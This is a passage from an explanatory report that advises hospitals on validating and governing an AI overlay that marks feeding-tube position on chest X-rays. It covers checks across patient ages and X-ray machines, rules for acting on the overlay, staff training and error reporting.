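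Hospitals should separately check how the software performs across patient ages. The Glasgow researchers trained a version of their model on patients aged 62 to 76, and its output shifted significantly when they gave it X-rays from younger or older adults. They excluded children under 16. Since GE HealthCare published no separate results for children, a children's hospital should test newborns, infants and older children as separate groups.

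The Glasgow model was most sensitive to a change in the make of X-ray machine. GE HealthCare's test covered at least eight makers, which should help, but a hospital should still use images from its own AMX Navigate machines where it can.

The hospital also has to decide who may act on the overlay. *Challenges for responsible AI design and workflow integration*, a study based on interviews and observation of clinical work, concludes that gaps remain in fitting feeding-tube AI into practice. A sensible rule would let anyone stop a feed because of the overlay but require the usual check before starting one, even when the overlay looks reassuring. This would keep most of the benefit of earlier correction. It would still cause some unnecessary delays, which the hospital should count too.

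Training should cover the plain X-ray as well as the software. According to *Accuracy of interpretation of nasogastric tube position on chest radiographs* (2024), a British study of radiographers, hospitals should teach image quality, how to find the tip, and the four questions before radiographers take over these checks. Nurses who use the overlay probably need much the same training, and they should also see examples where the overlay is wrong and others where it is right but the tube is in the lung.

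Staff need an easy way to report errors that harmed nobody. A useful report would include the software version, the original X-ray, the annotated copy, and what the clinician decided after seeing the markings. Because the annotated copies go to the PACS, the hospital could compare a sample with the radiologists' reports each month. That would catch faulty markings nobody had reported, but only the record of the clinician's decision would show whether the markings had influenced it.
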